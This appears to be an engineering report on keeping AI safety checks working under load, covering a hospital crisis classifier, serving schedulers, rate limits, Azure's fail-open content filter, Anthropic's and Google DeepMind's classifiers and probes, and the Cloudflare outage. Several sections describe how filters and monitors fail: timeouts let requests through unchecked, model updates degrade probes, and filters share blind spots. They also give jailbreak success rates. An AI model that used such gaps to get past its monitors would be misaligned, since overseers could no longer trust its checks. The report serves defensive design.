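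Handling the surge with staff alone would take 100 agents instead of 40, and most of them would have little to do on an ordinary day. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, nevertheless argues in Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) that the federal government should ensure companies have backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. Unlike a blackout marker, spare agents would also be useful in an earthquake. The existing 40 agents could also keep up by spending 12 seconds on each request instead of 30, but rushing would make mistakes more likely. Federal investigators found that one Waymo car illegally passed a school bus after relying on incorrect information from a remote agent.

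A company that suspends service early sheds load by refusing rides instead of safety checks. Zoox, another robotaxi company, told Markey that it monitors how busy its remote staff are and will make fewer robotaxis available if necessary. The table overstates the benefit of this remedy, because cars already on the road may still have to cross dark signals on the way to a depot. Suspending service at the first dark traffic signal would also have deprived San Francisco of five hours of a service that was running well, so a growing backlog is probably a better trigger.

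Waymo stopped its San Francisco service at 4 am on 23 November 2026, ahead of heavy rain and unusually high tides (Barmann, 2026, *Monday Morning Headlines*). A weather forecast made that possible, but an earthquake would strike while cars were already on the road, and the damage might also cut their connection to the remote staff.

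## Safety checks and paying traffic on the same language-model servers

Requests to a language model can pile up, as Waymo's confirmation requests did. The hospital's crisis check takes a patient's message and returns one word, but on a shared server it may have to wait behind requests hundreds of times longer.

### How a language-model server works

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the first stage, called prefill, it reads the whole prompt and can process many tokens at once. In the second, called decoding, it writes the reply one token at a time, and each new token takes another pass through the model.

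The server stores intermediate results for every token so far, so that it does not have to recompute them at each pass. This store, the KV cache, can be very large. Take a model with 32 layers that keeps 8 "keys" and 8 "values" per layer for each token, each a list of 128 two-byte numbers:

memory per token = 32 × (8 + 8) × 128 × 2 = 131,072 bytes

A 100,000-token prompt, about as long as a short novel, then takes up 13 GB, while a 400-token crisis check takes up 52 MB.

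Writing one reply at a time would leave most of a GPU idle, so servers process many requests together in a batch. With continuous batching, the server forms a new batch at every step, so a new request can join as soon as another finishes. *Quota-Based Aging for Prediction-Guided Scheduling in LLM Serving* (2026) models such a server. Each step has a token budget, which goes first to replies in progress, and new prompts share what is left. A new request also has to wait until the server has enough free memory for its cache.

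### How a short check gets stuck

Suppose a server reads 10,000 tokens a second. The booking system sends it a 100,000-token file of insurance documents, and a moment later a patient's message arrives for a crisis check. If the server reads the whole file without pausing, the check waits about 10 seconds.

The usual remedy is chunked prefill, which cuts long prompts into pieces. With pieces of 2,000 tokens, the server can switch to other work every 0.2 seconds. But chunking alone may not help the crisis check, because the check is a new prompt, and *Beyond Greedy Chunking* (2026) explains that chunking keeps a long prompt from blocking replies already in progress. In the simulator that *Quota-Based Aging* describes, the unfinished part of a prompt always goes ahead of other prompts, so the check would still wait almost 10 seconds while the server read all 50 pieces. The server also needs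 a priority rule that lets the check run before the next piece.

With such a rule, the check waits at most 0.2 seconds. Reading its 400 tokens takes another 0.04 seconds if it runs alone. If the server fills the rest of the step with 1,600 tokens of the insurance file, the check finishes only when the whole batch does, after 0.2 seconds. *Beyond Greedy Chunking* points out that current schedulers ignore this effect, so a request can get into a batch in time and still miss its deadline because the other requests in the batch slow it down.

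Smaller pieces shorten the wait, but each one adds a fixed overhead. If that overhead is 10 ms, 2,000-token pieces add half a second to the time it takes to read the file, and 200-token pieces add 5 seconds.

Pausing the file between pieces, a form of preemption, takes no extra computation, but the cache for the part already read stays in GPU memory, where it occupies 7.9 GB after 60,000 tokens. If the memory is full, the server has to make room before it can start the crisis check. It can delete the cache and spend 6 seconds rereading those tokens later, or copy the cache to the computer's main memory, which takes about 0.3 seconds each way over a 25 GB/s link. It is more efficient to keep a little GPU memory free for crisis checks, since 20 of them need only about 1 GB.

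### Serving several deadlines at once

Several recent research systems give each request its own deadline. The method in *Deadline-Aware Adaptive Prefill Chunking for Efficient Large Language Model Serving* (2026) adjusts the size of each piece to the time available. Suppose a patient's reply needs a new token every 10 ms and an overnight report needs one every 50 ms. If both last received a token 2 ms ago, the next step has to finish within 8 ms, so the server can read at most 80 tokens of a long prompt. Once the patient's reply is complete, the limit rises to 48 ms, or 480 tokens. (These token counts use the 10,000-token speed above and ignore the time needed to write the replies.)

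This protects replies in progress, but a crisis check is almost entirely prompt, and the server decides separately which prompt to read next. The prototype picks the oldest, but the method also works if the server picks the prompt whose first output token is due soonest, which would suit the hospital better. Under sustained overload, meeting the reply deadlines may leave no time for new prompts, and a crisis check could wait indefinitely while booking replies stay on schedule. The paper therefore adds a control that rejects or redirects new requests, and a rule that can let a prompt that has waited too long delay the replies by a limited amount.

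Bari, Hegde and de Veciana observe in *Optimal Scheduling Algorithms for LLM Inference* (2025) that Sarathi-Serve, a leading scheduler, treats every reply as if it had the strictest deadline. Their scheduler leaves a reply out of the batch until its next token is nearly due, which makes room for new prompts and lowers the median time to the first token. The crisis check gains more from this than a long booking reply does, because its classifier answers in one word and the first token is the whole answer. However, a lower median is little evidence that the slowest checks also get faster.

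*SLOs-Serve* (2025) describes a scheduler that estimates how long each coming batch will take and accepts a request only if it can meet the request's deadline. It sends the rest, 2% in the paper's example, to a fallback such as service without a guaranteed time. Cerebral's patients sent about 3,300 messages a day, so at that rate about 66 a day would go to the fallback, which is acceptable for bookings but not for crisis checks. *Niyama* (2025) runs several classes of service on one cluster and, during overload, lowers the priority of some requests early so that service declines gradually.

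Deadline scheduling puts the request due soonest first, regardless of its importance, so a booking reply due in 0.2 seconds would go ahead of a crisis check due in 1 second. A hospital that uses deadline scheduling should also mark crisis checks as requests that the server may not decline or move to a lower priority.

### A separate pool at Uber

Uber runs its guardrail, a classifier that keeps customer-facing AI agents within their intended jobs, on a serving system built for it. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 30 billion parameters, about 3 billion of which are active for each token.

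Safety checks suit a separate pool because their requests are all similar. The classifier outputs a single token, "allow" or "block". About 93% of its input is fixed instructions, which the server caches. For a 2,000-token prompt, the server would have to process only about 140 new tokens. The server also rejects prompts above a length limit before they reach the GPU, so no request can hold up the others for long.

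Uber tested one GPU with 5 to 50 requests a second and a limit of 4,096 tokens per prompt. The 90th-percentile latency stayed between 57 and 61 ms across all loads. The 99th-percentile latency rose from 77 ms to 104 ms and passed Uber's 100 ms objective at 30 requests a second. These times exclude the network and the rest of the application. The GPU was never more than 65% busy, so keeping latency this steady means leaving some capacity unused. The new design also cut the time per check by about 30% compared with Uber's earlier general-purpose servers, though the test does not show how much of that came from isolation rather than the other improvements.

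The length limit rejects 2.1% of Uber's production prompts. A hospital should not reject messages for their length, because crisis messages tend to be longer. It could instead split a long message into overlapping parts and check each one.

Some of the idle capacity can be used. *Cascade* (2026) describes systems that start background tasks only when interactive load falls below a threshold such as 60%. The hospital could let its crisis servers write overnight reports under the same rule, provided that they stop as soon as message volume rises.

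### When load changes the answer

A language model can give different answers to the same prompt depending on how busy the server is, even at temperature zero, the setting at which it always picks the most likely next token.

This happens because computers round numbers, which makes the order of addition matter. If a computer keeps only three significant digits, then:

(1000 + 4) + 4 = 1000, because 1004 rounds to 1000 both times

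1000 + (4 + 4) = 1010, because 1008 rounds to 1010

The order in which a GPU kernel adds numbers often depends on batch size. In a large batch, each core can add up all the numbers for one request. In a small batch, this would leave some cores idle, so the kernel may split one sum among several cores and then combine the results. Batch size varies with load, so a rush of bookings can change the last digits of a crisis score even though no data passes from one request to another.

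In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* identified this as the main reason language-model services give varying answers at temperature zero. The company, an AI developer, gave a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, generating 1,000 tokens each time. It got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and 8 in "New York City".

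The company then wrote batch-invariant kernels, which add each request's numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers came out identical. The hardest part was attention, the operation that relates each token to the earlier ones. Ordinary kernels divide a long sum into enough pieces to keep the cores busy. The new kernels use pieces of a fixed size, so a sum over 1,000 tokens always becomes three pieces of 256 and one of 232.

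Batch-invariant kernels made the server slower. In a test with a smaller model, 1,000 short replies took 26 seconds with the ordinary kernels, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version and 42 seconds with a better attention kernel. The company had done little to optimise the kernels, so later versions may be faster.

vLLM and SGLang, two open-source serving programs, have since adopted the approach. Gond and colleagues argue in *LLM-42* (2026) that it suits real servers poorly, because one request that needs reproducible output forces its whole batch through the slower kernels. In their example, throughput fell by 56%. On a shared server, protecting the crisis check in this way would slow down bookings as well, but in a separate pool only the crisis checks would run slower. Replacing a kernel can also bring the problem back. *God Does Not Play Dice* (2026) therefore makes batch invariance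 an acceptance test for GPU kernels that language models write.

### What this could mean for a crisis score

The closest safety measurements concern refusals. Kadadekar (2026), in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, compared models' answers to the same prompts at batch sizes from 1 to 32. Automated scoring found that batching changed 0.51% of the safety results in three small models. But when Kadadekar read 63 of the changed cases, only 17 were real changes in behaviour, which implies a rate of about 0.16%.

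A wider test of 15 models, scored automatically, found rates from 0% to 2.39%. Answers changed from compliance to refusal 159 times and from refusal to compliance 81 times, so batching did not consistently make the models less safe. The models whose wording changed most under batching also tended to change their refusals most, which gives operators an easy way to find the models whose refusals are least stable under batching.

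Kadadekar then reran 55 suspect cases from the three small models. With ordinary vLLM, 22 results changed, and with its batch-invariant mode none did, which is good evidence that batching was the cause. The rates are less certain, because one person judged the 63 cases and the models were much smaller than those behind most commercial services.

These measurements don't cover crisis classifiers, so any effect on them is an inference. Suppose the hospital alerts a nurse when a message scores at least 0.8. The same message might score 0.8001 on a quiet server at three in the morning and 0.7999 in a full batch during the nine o'clock booking rush, so the nurse would get the alert only at the quiet hour. If the 0.16% rate applied to Cerebral's roughly 560 crisis messages a month, about one result a month would change, either adding or removing an alert. The true figure could be lower, because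 small differences can't build up in a one-word answer as they can over a hundred tokens.

Even so, testing the detector with one message at a time could miss the problem. The hospital should test it at the batch sizes of its busiest hour and also have a nurse review messages that score just below the threshold.

### Rate limits at outside suppliers

A hospital that buys access to a model from a supplier can't control how the supplier's servers schedule requests, and its teams have to share one allowance. Anthropic's *Rate limits* lists each model's per-minute caps on an organisation's requests, input tokens and output tokens. The smallest standard allowance for Claude Haiku 5.5 is 4,000 requests and 2 million input tokens a minute.

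Suppose the marketing team uses that model to summarise 50,000 old chats of 4,000 tokens each. The job needs 200 million tokens, which is the hospital's whole allowance for 100 minutes. Anthropic replenishes the allowance continuously, but a job that sends requests as fast as it can would use the new tokens as soon as they were available, so Anthropic would refuse many of the crisis checks during those 100 minutes.

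The hospital can divide the allowance among workspaces, which OpenAI calls projects. But Anthropic describes its limits as maximums, "not guaranteed minimums", so giving the crisis workspace a limit of 500,000 tokens a minute does not reserve those tokens. To keep them free, the hospital has to limit marketing to 1.5 million tokens a minute. The summaries then take 133 minutes, and the remaining 500,000 tokens are enough for 500 crisis checks a minute at 1,000 tokens each. Every other commercial workspace needs a limit too, or together they could use up the tokens left for crisis checks.

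Old chats don't need to be checked right away, so an even better solution is to send them through the supplier's batch service, which handles large jobs without promising immediate answers. Anthropic and OpenAI both set limits for their batch services that are separate from those for ordinary requests.

Dividing the allowance still leaves several ways for one team to block another:

- **Sudden growth.** Anthropic limits how quickly an organisation's use of a model can rise. OpenAI's *Rate limits* advises customers who reach 1 million input tokens a minute to grow by no more than 50% every 15 minutes. When flu bookings open at nine, the supplier might refuse crisis checks even though every team is within its limit.
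- **Shared models.** Some OpenAI models draw on one common limit, so moving the crisis classifier to a closely related model may not separate it from bookings.
- **Failed requests.** OpenAI counts unsuccessful requests toward the limit per minute. A marketing script that keeps retrying can use up the allowance without finishing any work.
- **Spending.** On Anthropic's Build tier, an organisation can spend $1,000 a month. After that, its access stops until the next month unless it gets a higher limit. If marketing used up the budget on the 20th, the crisis classifier could be off for ten days.

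OpenAI also offers spending limits for individual projects. Its *Rate limits and spend with Terraform* distinguishes these limits from spend alerts, which notify a team but do not stop its requests. The hospital should put hard limits on marketing and only an alert on crisis detection.

### Priority by payment

Suppliers also sell faster service. Mistral's *Priority Tier* describes a queue that is served before standard traffic during high load, and xAI's *Advanced API Usage* describes earlier scheduling at a higher price per token when priority capacity is available. An advertising company that pays for priority can therefore be served before a crisis line that does not.

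OpenAI's Fast mode, called priority processing until July 2026, is up to 2.5 times as fast as its standard service. Crisis checks are short, so the extra cost need not deter the hospital. OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers* lists a price per million input tokens of $0.20 for GPT-6 Luna and $4 for GPT-6.1 Sol. At 1,000 tokens per check, checking Cerebral's 102,471 monthly messages would cost about $20 a month with Luna or $410 with Sol, plus a small charge for the one-word answers.

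But paying for speed does not separate one hospital team's traffic from another's. According to OpenAI's *Fast mode*, the fast and standard services share one rate limit for each model, so marketing's requests can still use it up. OpenAI may also move fast requests to standard speed if total traffic across a customer's projects grows too quickly.

The guarantees are also poorly suited to crisis detection. An uptime of 99.9% still allows 43 minutes of failure in a 30-day month. The speed guarantees OpenAI lists for GPT-5.6 and earlier models set a minimum number of tokens per second, which measures how fast a model writes a long reply, but a crisis check needs a limit on the time to the first token.

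Customers can buy capacity in advance through OpenAI's Reserved Tier, which covers an agreed amount of spending per minute on one model and adds to the customer's rate limits. A booking assistant on the same model could use up the reserved capacity, so the hospital should reserve capacity on a model that only the crisis classifier uses. Anthropic no longer sells new commitments for its Priority Tier.

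### A layout for the hospital chatbot

A hospital that relies on an outside supplier could combine these protections as follows.

1. **A separate project.** Crisis detection gets its own project and access key, on a model that no commercial feature uses and that has its own rate limit.
2. **Quotas on everyone else.** The limits of all commercial projects add up to no more than three-quarters of any allowance they share with crisis detection. Their spending limits also leave enough of the monthly budget for crisis checks.
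3. **One gateway.** Every call passes through a small program that sends crisis checks first and releases bookings gradually when they surge. *Scheduling the Unschedulable* (2026) studies this kind of scheduling on the customer's side, where the supplier's own rules are invisible. Its experiments use a simulated supplier, so the hospital would have to measure the benefit itself.
4. **A pinned model version.** The classifier names an exact version instead of "the latest". Before changing it, the hospital runs the new version on the same messages without acting on its results, as Uber does with new guardrail policies.
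5. **A local fallback.** If the supplier refuses a check or fails to answer within, say, two seconds, a small classifier on the hospital's own computer takes over.

The hospital can't pin a model indefinitely, because suppliers retire old models. Anthropic has already deprecated Claude Opus 4.5, for example. Pinning also doesn't guarantee consistent answers. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that changing the batch size, the number of GPUs or the GPU version can significantly alter a model's responses. The hospital should therefore repeat its crisis tests regularly, even when it has changed nothing itself.

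The fallback can be very small. *Reflex-Guard* (2026) describes a safety filter that uses a 33-million-parameter model to turn each prompt into a list of numbers, then applies a simple classifier, all on ordinary hardware. A version for crisis detection would need its own training examples and would probably miss more crises than a large model. It would also have to keep up with a booking rush, one of the times when the supplier is most likely to start refusing requests.

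## Content filters: separate models, shared computation and missed deadlines

A content filter is a classifier that inspects a language model's inputs or outputs and can block them, unlike the hospital's crisis check, which only alerts a nurse. The filter's operator has to decide whether to use a separate model or reuse the main model's calculations, and what happens to a request when the filter is late.

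### When Azure's filter is late

Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's hosted version of OpenAI's models, runs separate classifiers on each prompt and each answer. They check for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and rate each as safe, low, medium or high. The service blocks anything rated medium or high by default, according to Microsoft's *Configure content filters*.

The filter fails open. According to the April 2026 version of Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, a request still completes, without filtering, if the filtering system is down or can't finish in time. The response has the usual success code and end-of-answer marker. Only an error object with the message "The contents are not filtered" shows the failure, and Microsoft advises developers to check for it. Microsoft's *Content filtering* described the same behaviour in October 2024, so the policy appears settled.

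A developer could easily miss the error. The 2024 documentation puts it in a field named "content_filter_result", and the 2026 version in "content_filter_results". The change may only correct a typo, but a program that looks under one name will not find an error stored under the other. A safer program would accept an answer only if the response includes the filter's ratings for all four categories, which Azure returns when annotations are on. The system would then fail closed rather than open, although this check would not catch a filter that returns a default rating instead of a real one.

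The hospital would also need to plan for patients who write about self-harm. Even when the filter works as intended, these patients could get an error message, because Azure may block the prompt. According to the 2024 documentation, the error includes the category and severity, so the hospital's program could forward the patient's message to a nurse. The hospital should not depend on this for crisis detection, since Azure may skip the filter at busy times.

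Filter developers also have to test the software around their filters. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) built filters at Anthropic and report in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that infrastructure bugs could let harmful requests through however good the classifier was. They recommend testing the whole system end to end. For an Azure customer, that would include simulating a filter failure and checking what the application does with the answer.

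### Failing open or failing closed

Suppose a service handles 1,000,000 requests a day, of which 0.1% are harmful, and its filter misses the deadline on 2%. If the timeouts are random:

late checks = 1,000,000 × 2% = 20,000

harmful requests among them = 20,000 × 0.1% = 20

A filter that fails open would let about 20 harmful requests through unchecked each day. The number could be much higher if harmful requests tend to arrive when the filter is busy. Suppose all 20,000 timeouts fall in a busy period with 100,000 requests, so that one check in five is late. If half of the day's 1,000 harmful requests arrive in that period, 100 of them go unchecked. Checks on long messages may also time out more often, and many crisis messages would be long.

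Even a working filter misses some harmful requests. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that attempts to get past a model's safeguards succeeded 86% of the time without the company's first filters and 4.4% of the time with them. If all 1,000 harmful requests were attempts of that kind, the number that succeed would be:

every request checked: 1,000 × 4.4% = 44

20 requests unchecked: 980 × 4.4% + 20 × 86% ≈ 60

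A timeout rate of 2% would therefore increase the number of successes by more than a third. The effect would be smaller for plainly worded harmful questions, because the model itself would probably refuse many of them.

Failing closed stops all 20 harmful requests but also refuses 19,980 harmless ones. That is a high refusal rate by the industry's standards. Anthropic's first filters refused an extra 0.38% of requests, and Cunningham and colleagues count that among the reasons the filters were hard to deploy. Failing closed at a 2% timeout rate would refuse about five times as many.

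It also turns a filter outage into a product outage. If the model and the filter each work 99.9% of the time and fail independently, the product works 99.8% of the time, so its expected downtime doubles. Retries would add to the load on a filter that is already behind.

Failing closed is easiest to justify when one harmful answer could hurt many people and a refused user loses only some time, as with questions about biological weapons. It would be a poor choice for a hate-speech filter on a tool nurses use to look up drug doses, because blocking a lookup could do more harm than letting hate speech through.

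Operators also have options between the extremes. They can hold the answer until the check finishes, while the model can keep writing, use a smaller backup filter, or refuse unchecked requests only for risky features. The table applies these options to the 20,000 late checks under three assumptions: nine in ten late checks finish within two more seconds; the backup filter catches 80% of harmful requests and wrongly blocks 1% of harmless ones; and risky features receive 10% of all requests and 90% of harmful ones. The table excludes the main filter's mistakes.

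| Response to a late check | Harmful requests let through | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Fail open | 20 | 0 |
| Fail closed | 0 | 19,980 |
| Hold for two seconds, then refuse | 0 | About 2,000 |
| Use the backup filter | 4 | About 200 |
| Refuse only for risky features | 2 | About 1,980 |

Holding answers until they are checked works for short delays but not for a full outage, when no check finishes. A backup filter keeps working during the outage if it runs on different servers. Turning off risky features requires no second filter. The hospital could keep its booking forms working while the chatbot stops answering free-text questions about medicines.

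### Anthropic's separate filters

*Constitutional Classifiers* (January 2025) introduced Anthropic's first filters, which were separately trained models. One checked prompts and another checked answers. Anthropic wrote a "constitution", a list of rules about what the main model may help with, and used it to generate training examples. The rules allow help with college chemistry homework, for example, but not with making chemical weapons.

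These filters added 23.7% to the cost of running the main model because separate models had to read every prompt and answer. In a sample of 5,000 conversations, they led to about 19 extra refusals (0.38%), and the true rate could plausibly have been anywhere from 0.2% to 0.6%.

### Filters that reuse the main model's calculations

For every token, each layer of a language model produces a list of numbers called activations, which later layers use. A linear probe is a small classifier that multiplies each of these numbers by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a score. For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer, the cost is roughly:

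2 × 46 × 4,096 ≈ 377,000 operations per token

A separate filter with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, over 20,000 times as many.

The probe produces a score at every token, and the developer has to turn these scores into one decision. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that a plain average works badly on long texts because a short harmful passage hardly affects it. If 10 tokens score 0.9 and 990 score 0.1, the average is only 0.108. They instead used a running average that gives half its weight to the newest token, and took its highest value. In this example, that value would reach almost 0.9 if the 10 tokens were consecutive.

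They also tried a compromise in which the filter shares most of the main model but has its own retrained copy of the last layer. This filter adds only about one layer's worth of computation, and it performed slightly better than a separate filter that adds about 25%. Training the copy leaves the production model unchanged, but an update to the shared layers can still change the filter's results.

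The system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* combines a probe with a separate filter:

1. The probe scores every exchange while the main model is writing.
2. If the score passes a threshold, a separate classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the prompt and answer together.
3. The system combines the two scores, with a weight of 55% on the probe and 45% on the classifier, and uses the result to decide whether to refuse.

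Anthropic ran this system on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in December 2025 as a shadow deployment, a trial that does not affect users. The probe sent 5.5% of exchanges to the classifier for a second check, and the system would have refused 0.05% of all exchanges. Anthropic estimates that the system would add about 1% to computation if applied to Claude Opus 4.0 traffic.

The saving in computation is much better established than the improvement in refusals. Anthropic advertises an 87% drop in refusals from the first system's 0.38%. But when Cunningham and colleagues ran their own implementation of the first system on production traffic, it refused 0.073%, which makes the drop about a third. Two intermediate versions refused less than the final one, at 0.038% and 0.036%.

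The evidence on security is also limited. Testers spent over 1,700 hours on 198,000 attempts to defeat the final system and found one serious weakness. At the previous version's rate, the expected number was 1.7, so the difference could easily be chance. The test gave no sign that the final system, which uses less computation, is weaker.

With this two-stage design, if 2% of the separate classifier's checks are late, that affects 1,100 requests per million instead of 20,000, so the operator could reasonably fail closed. Failing open would be riskier than before, because the probe has already marked the late requests as suspicious. The operator could also use the probe's score as the backup filter, since it is available even when the classifier is down.

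### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes Google DeepMind's work on detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. This is difficult because many harmless requests look similar, such as a student's question about how a famous data breach happened. The researchers compared probes with a filter that needs more computation, in which Gemini 2.5 Flash reads and classifies each prompt.

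Their selected probe computes a weighted average over each run of ten tokens and uses the highest average. This let them train it on short prompts and still use it on prompts of close to a million tokens. Training another probe directly on such long prompts cost 22 times as much.

| Filter | Ordinary short prompts wrongly flagged | Harmless security questions wrongly flagged | Short attack prompts missed | Long attack prompts missed | Weighted error |
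|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 14.1% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 2.0% |
| Selected probe | 0.7% | 6.7% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 2.6% |
| Probe with a plain average | 1.1% | 11.4% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 6.2% |

The weighted error also covers other kinds of prompts and counts a wrongly flagged ordinary prompt ten times as heavily as a missed attack. Flash has a lower weighted error than any of the probes, despite the claim in one of the paper's captions that the probes outperform language models. It is fairer to call the best probes comparable to Flash, which is still impressive given that they cost less than a ten-thousandth as much.

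The selected probe flags 0.7% of ordinary prompts, or 7,000 in every million, so an operator could hardly refuse every request it flags. Kramár and colleagues therefore tested a two-stage version that uses the probe's result when its score is very high or very low and sends the rest, around 8% of prompts, to Flash. This version had a lower error than either filter alone, although the uncertainty ranges overlap. Google has since deployed probes in public versions of Gemini, and the researchers say their findings informed that work.

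### The price of reuse

A probe runs on the main model's servers, so an overload or fault there affects both. This matters less for missed deadlines, because the model can't write an answer without producing the activations that the probe needs, so the two tend to stop together. With a separate filter, the model can go on answering while the filter is down. But a hospital that buys access to a model from an outside supplier usually gets only text, so it can't add its own probe.

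The greater drawback is that every update to the main model may change the filter. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on two small open models, froze the probes and then updated the models in twelve ways. The main measure was AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Duan counted a fall of at least 0.05 as a big drop.

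Quantization, which stores the model's weights less precisely to save memory, caused big drops in 1.9% of cases, while fine-tuning caused them in 43% to 54%, depending on the method. Across all the updates, probes for personal information had big drops in 57% of cases, compared with 8% for probes that separate unsafe prompts from safe ones that resemble them. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) likewise found that fine-tuning models to refuse harmful requests made standard probes worse, but quantization alone did not.

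Harmful and harmless prompts usually remained distinguishable after fine-tuning, since probes retrained on the updated model recovered most of the lost performance. In a smaller set of tests, Duan repaired all 111 damaged cases without new labels by mapping the updated model's activations back to the original ones. Duan recommends rechecking probes after any fine-tuning.

An operator who rechecks only AUC could miss a serious failure. If an update adds 0.1 to every score, the prompts stay in the same order and AUC doesn't change, but more harmless prompts exceed the threshold and get flagged. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured this effect on 16 public model updates, using thresholds set to flag 1% of harmless prompts. The share of harmless prompts flagged at least doubled in 10 of 18 comparisons and fell by at least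 half in one. In the worst case, it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. AUC changed by at most 0.0058 across all comparisons.

In a two-stage system, such a change would also increase the load on the separate classifier. If an update made the probe escalate 15 times as many harmless exchanges, the classifier would need roughly 15 times the capacity. Without that extra capacity, checks would start to miss their deadlines, even though the classifier had not changed and traffic had not grown.

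As a simple repair, Shire and Kim ran stored harmless prompts through the updated model and reset the probe's threshold so that it again flagged 1% of them. In the nine comparisons of their first phase, this returned the false-positive rate to its target without any new labels. The operator has to protect the stored prompts from tampering and should also test known harmful prompts, since a probe can have the right false-positive rate and still miss harmful prompts.

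A separate crisis classifier avoids this work because it reads the patient's message, which stays the same when the booking team retrains its model. A separate filter on answers may still need rechecking, because a retrained model may phrase its answers differently.

### When filters make the same mistakes

Separate servers and separate update schedules do not guarantee independent mistakes. As filters in the Google DeepMind tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 8.6% of short attack prompts and Gemini 2.5 Pro missed 16.0%. Suppose a service used both and blocked a prompt if either flagged it. If their errors were independent, together they would miss:

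16.0% × 8.6% = 1.4%

If Pro also missed every prompt that Flash missed, the pair would still miss 8.6%. Similarly, a filter built on the same base model as the main model may miss the requests that the main model wrongly answers.

Errors can also spread through training data. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues used Claude 3.5 models to generate their training examples, so any kind of harmful request those models failed to produce would be missing from the training data of every filter that used those examples. In the later work, a classifier based on Claude Sonnet 4 labelled the training data for one probe, which may have learned the classifier's mistakes.

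Cunningham, Wei and colleagues compared how three filters ranked the same attempts to get past Claude's safeguards, from least to most harmful. Two were separate language models, one based on Claude Haiku 4.5 and the other about a third its size. The third was a probe on Claude Sonnet 4. The two language models' rankings agreed more closely with each other than the probe's did with the Haiku filter's. Combining the probe with the Haiku filter also stopped more attacks than combining the two language models.

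This is a little surprising, because the probe depends on the model it protects, while the other two filters are separate from it. It suggests that using a different kind of filter can matter more than using a separate one. But similar rankings are only indirect evidence of shared errors, since two filters can agree because both are right. The comparison also covers only the filters, so it does not show how often a filter misses requests that the main model wrongly answers.

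An operator can measure how much protection a filter adds by collecting harmful requests that the main model answered in testing and running the filter on those alone. A filter might catch 95% of all harmful requests but only 60% of these, and the lower figure is the better guide. For the hospital, a phrase list like Cerebral's would be a crude second check on a language-model detector, but the two would probably miss different messages.

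## Cloudflare's November 2025 outage: a data change in one feature stops the whole service

A faulty classifier can also stop the service it is part of. On 18 November 2025, Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects other organisations' websites, distributed a data file that was too large for its bot detector. Many of those websites then showed error pages for about three hours. According to Privacy Guides' *Cloudflare Explains Plan for Resilience After Multiple Outages* (2025), about 20% of all websites use Cloudflare.

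Cloudflare's reports document in detail how an optional machine-learning feature stopped an essential service. They describe error pages and failed logins rather than injuries, and Cloudflare's network is not a life-safety system, but safety functions elsewhere may depend on it. *Cloudflare Outage Analysis* (2025), by the Cisco-owned network-monitoring company ThousandEyes, lists OpenAI and Anthropic among the services affected, so a hospital that bought its crisis checks from either might have lost them that day.

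### From a permission change to a crash

Every request to a Cloudflare customer's website passes through a program called the core proxy, which applies the customer's security settings. Its Bot Management module uses a machine-learning model to score how likely each request is to come from a bot. Customers can block requests based on the score.

The model needs a feature file, which lists the traits of a request that the model uses. Cloudflare generated a new file every five minutes and sent it to all its machines. *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Prince, 2025) describes how one of these files stopped the proxy (all times are UTC).

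1. At 11:05, engineers changed the permissions in a database so that its users could see the details of a second set of tables. This was part of a project to run queries under individual accounts, which would keep one user's bad query from affecting others.
2. The program that builds the feature file ran its usual query for the columns of a table, without specifying which database it meant. The query now returned columns from both sets of tables, so the list contained duplicates.
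3. The number of rows more than doubled and passed 200, the most features the module could accept. The proxy reserves memory for the features in advance, so it needs a limit.
4. The code that loaded the file did not handle the resulting error. The program crashed, and visitors got an error page.

The model normally used about 60 features, and doubling that gives only 120. Prince does not explain where the other rows came from.

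Two of these steps involved isolation measures. The permission change was meant to contain bad queries, and the limit on features helped stop one module from taking too much memory.

The permission change also reached the database gradually. This should have limited the damage, but each feature file went to the whole network, so one query on an updated part of the database was enough to break the network. Five minutes later, a query on a part not yet updated could produce a good file, and the network would recover. ThousandEyes describes how the same test could succeed at 11:35, fail at 11:40 and succeed again at 11:45.

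This pattern led Cloudflare's engineers to wrongly suspect an attack. By coincidence, the company's status page, which runs on another company's systems, went down at the same time. An automated test had detected the problem at 11:31, but the team did not focus on restoring an older feature file until 13:37. Core traffic was largely back by 14:30, and all services were back by 17:06.

### A loud failure and a silent one

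Cloudflare was moving customers from an old version of the proxy to a new one at the time. The new version crashed, while the old one kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero. Low scores indicate bots, so customers who used the scores to block bots also blocked people. Customers on the old version whose rules did not use the scores noticed nothing.

The crash was more disruptive, but it was obvious. An online shop on the old version would have seen a sudden rise in visitors blocked as bots, as it would during a bot attack. Prince doesn't say how many legitimate visitors these rules blocked.

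If a crisis detector scored every message zero, the failure would be even harder to notice, because no nurse would get an alert. At Cerebral's rate, a crisis message arrives about every 80 minutes on average. If these messages arrive at random, about one gap in 100 between them lasts longer than six hours, so an alarm that went off after six hours without one would give a false warning about every five days. The hospital would find the fault much sooner by monitoring the scores. Cerebral's patients sent more than two messages a minute, so a run of identical scores would be noticeable within minutes.

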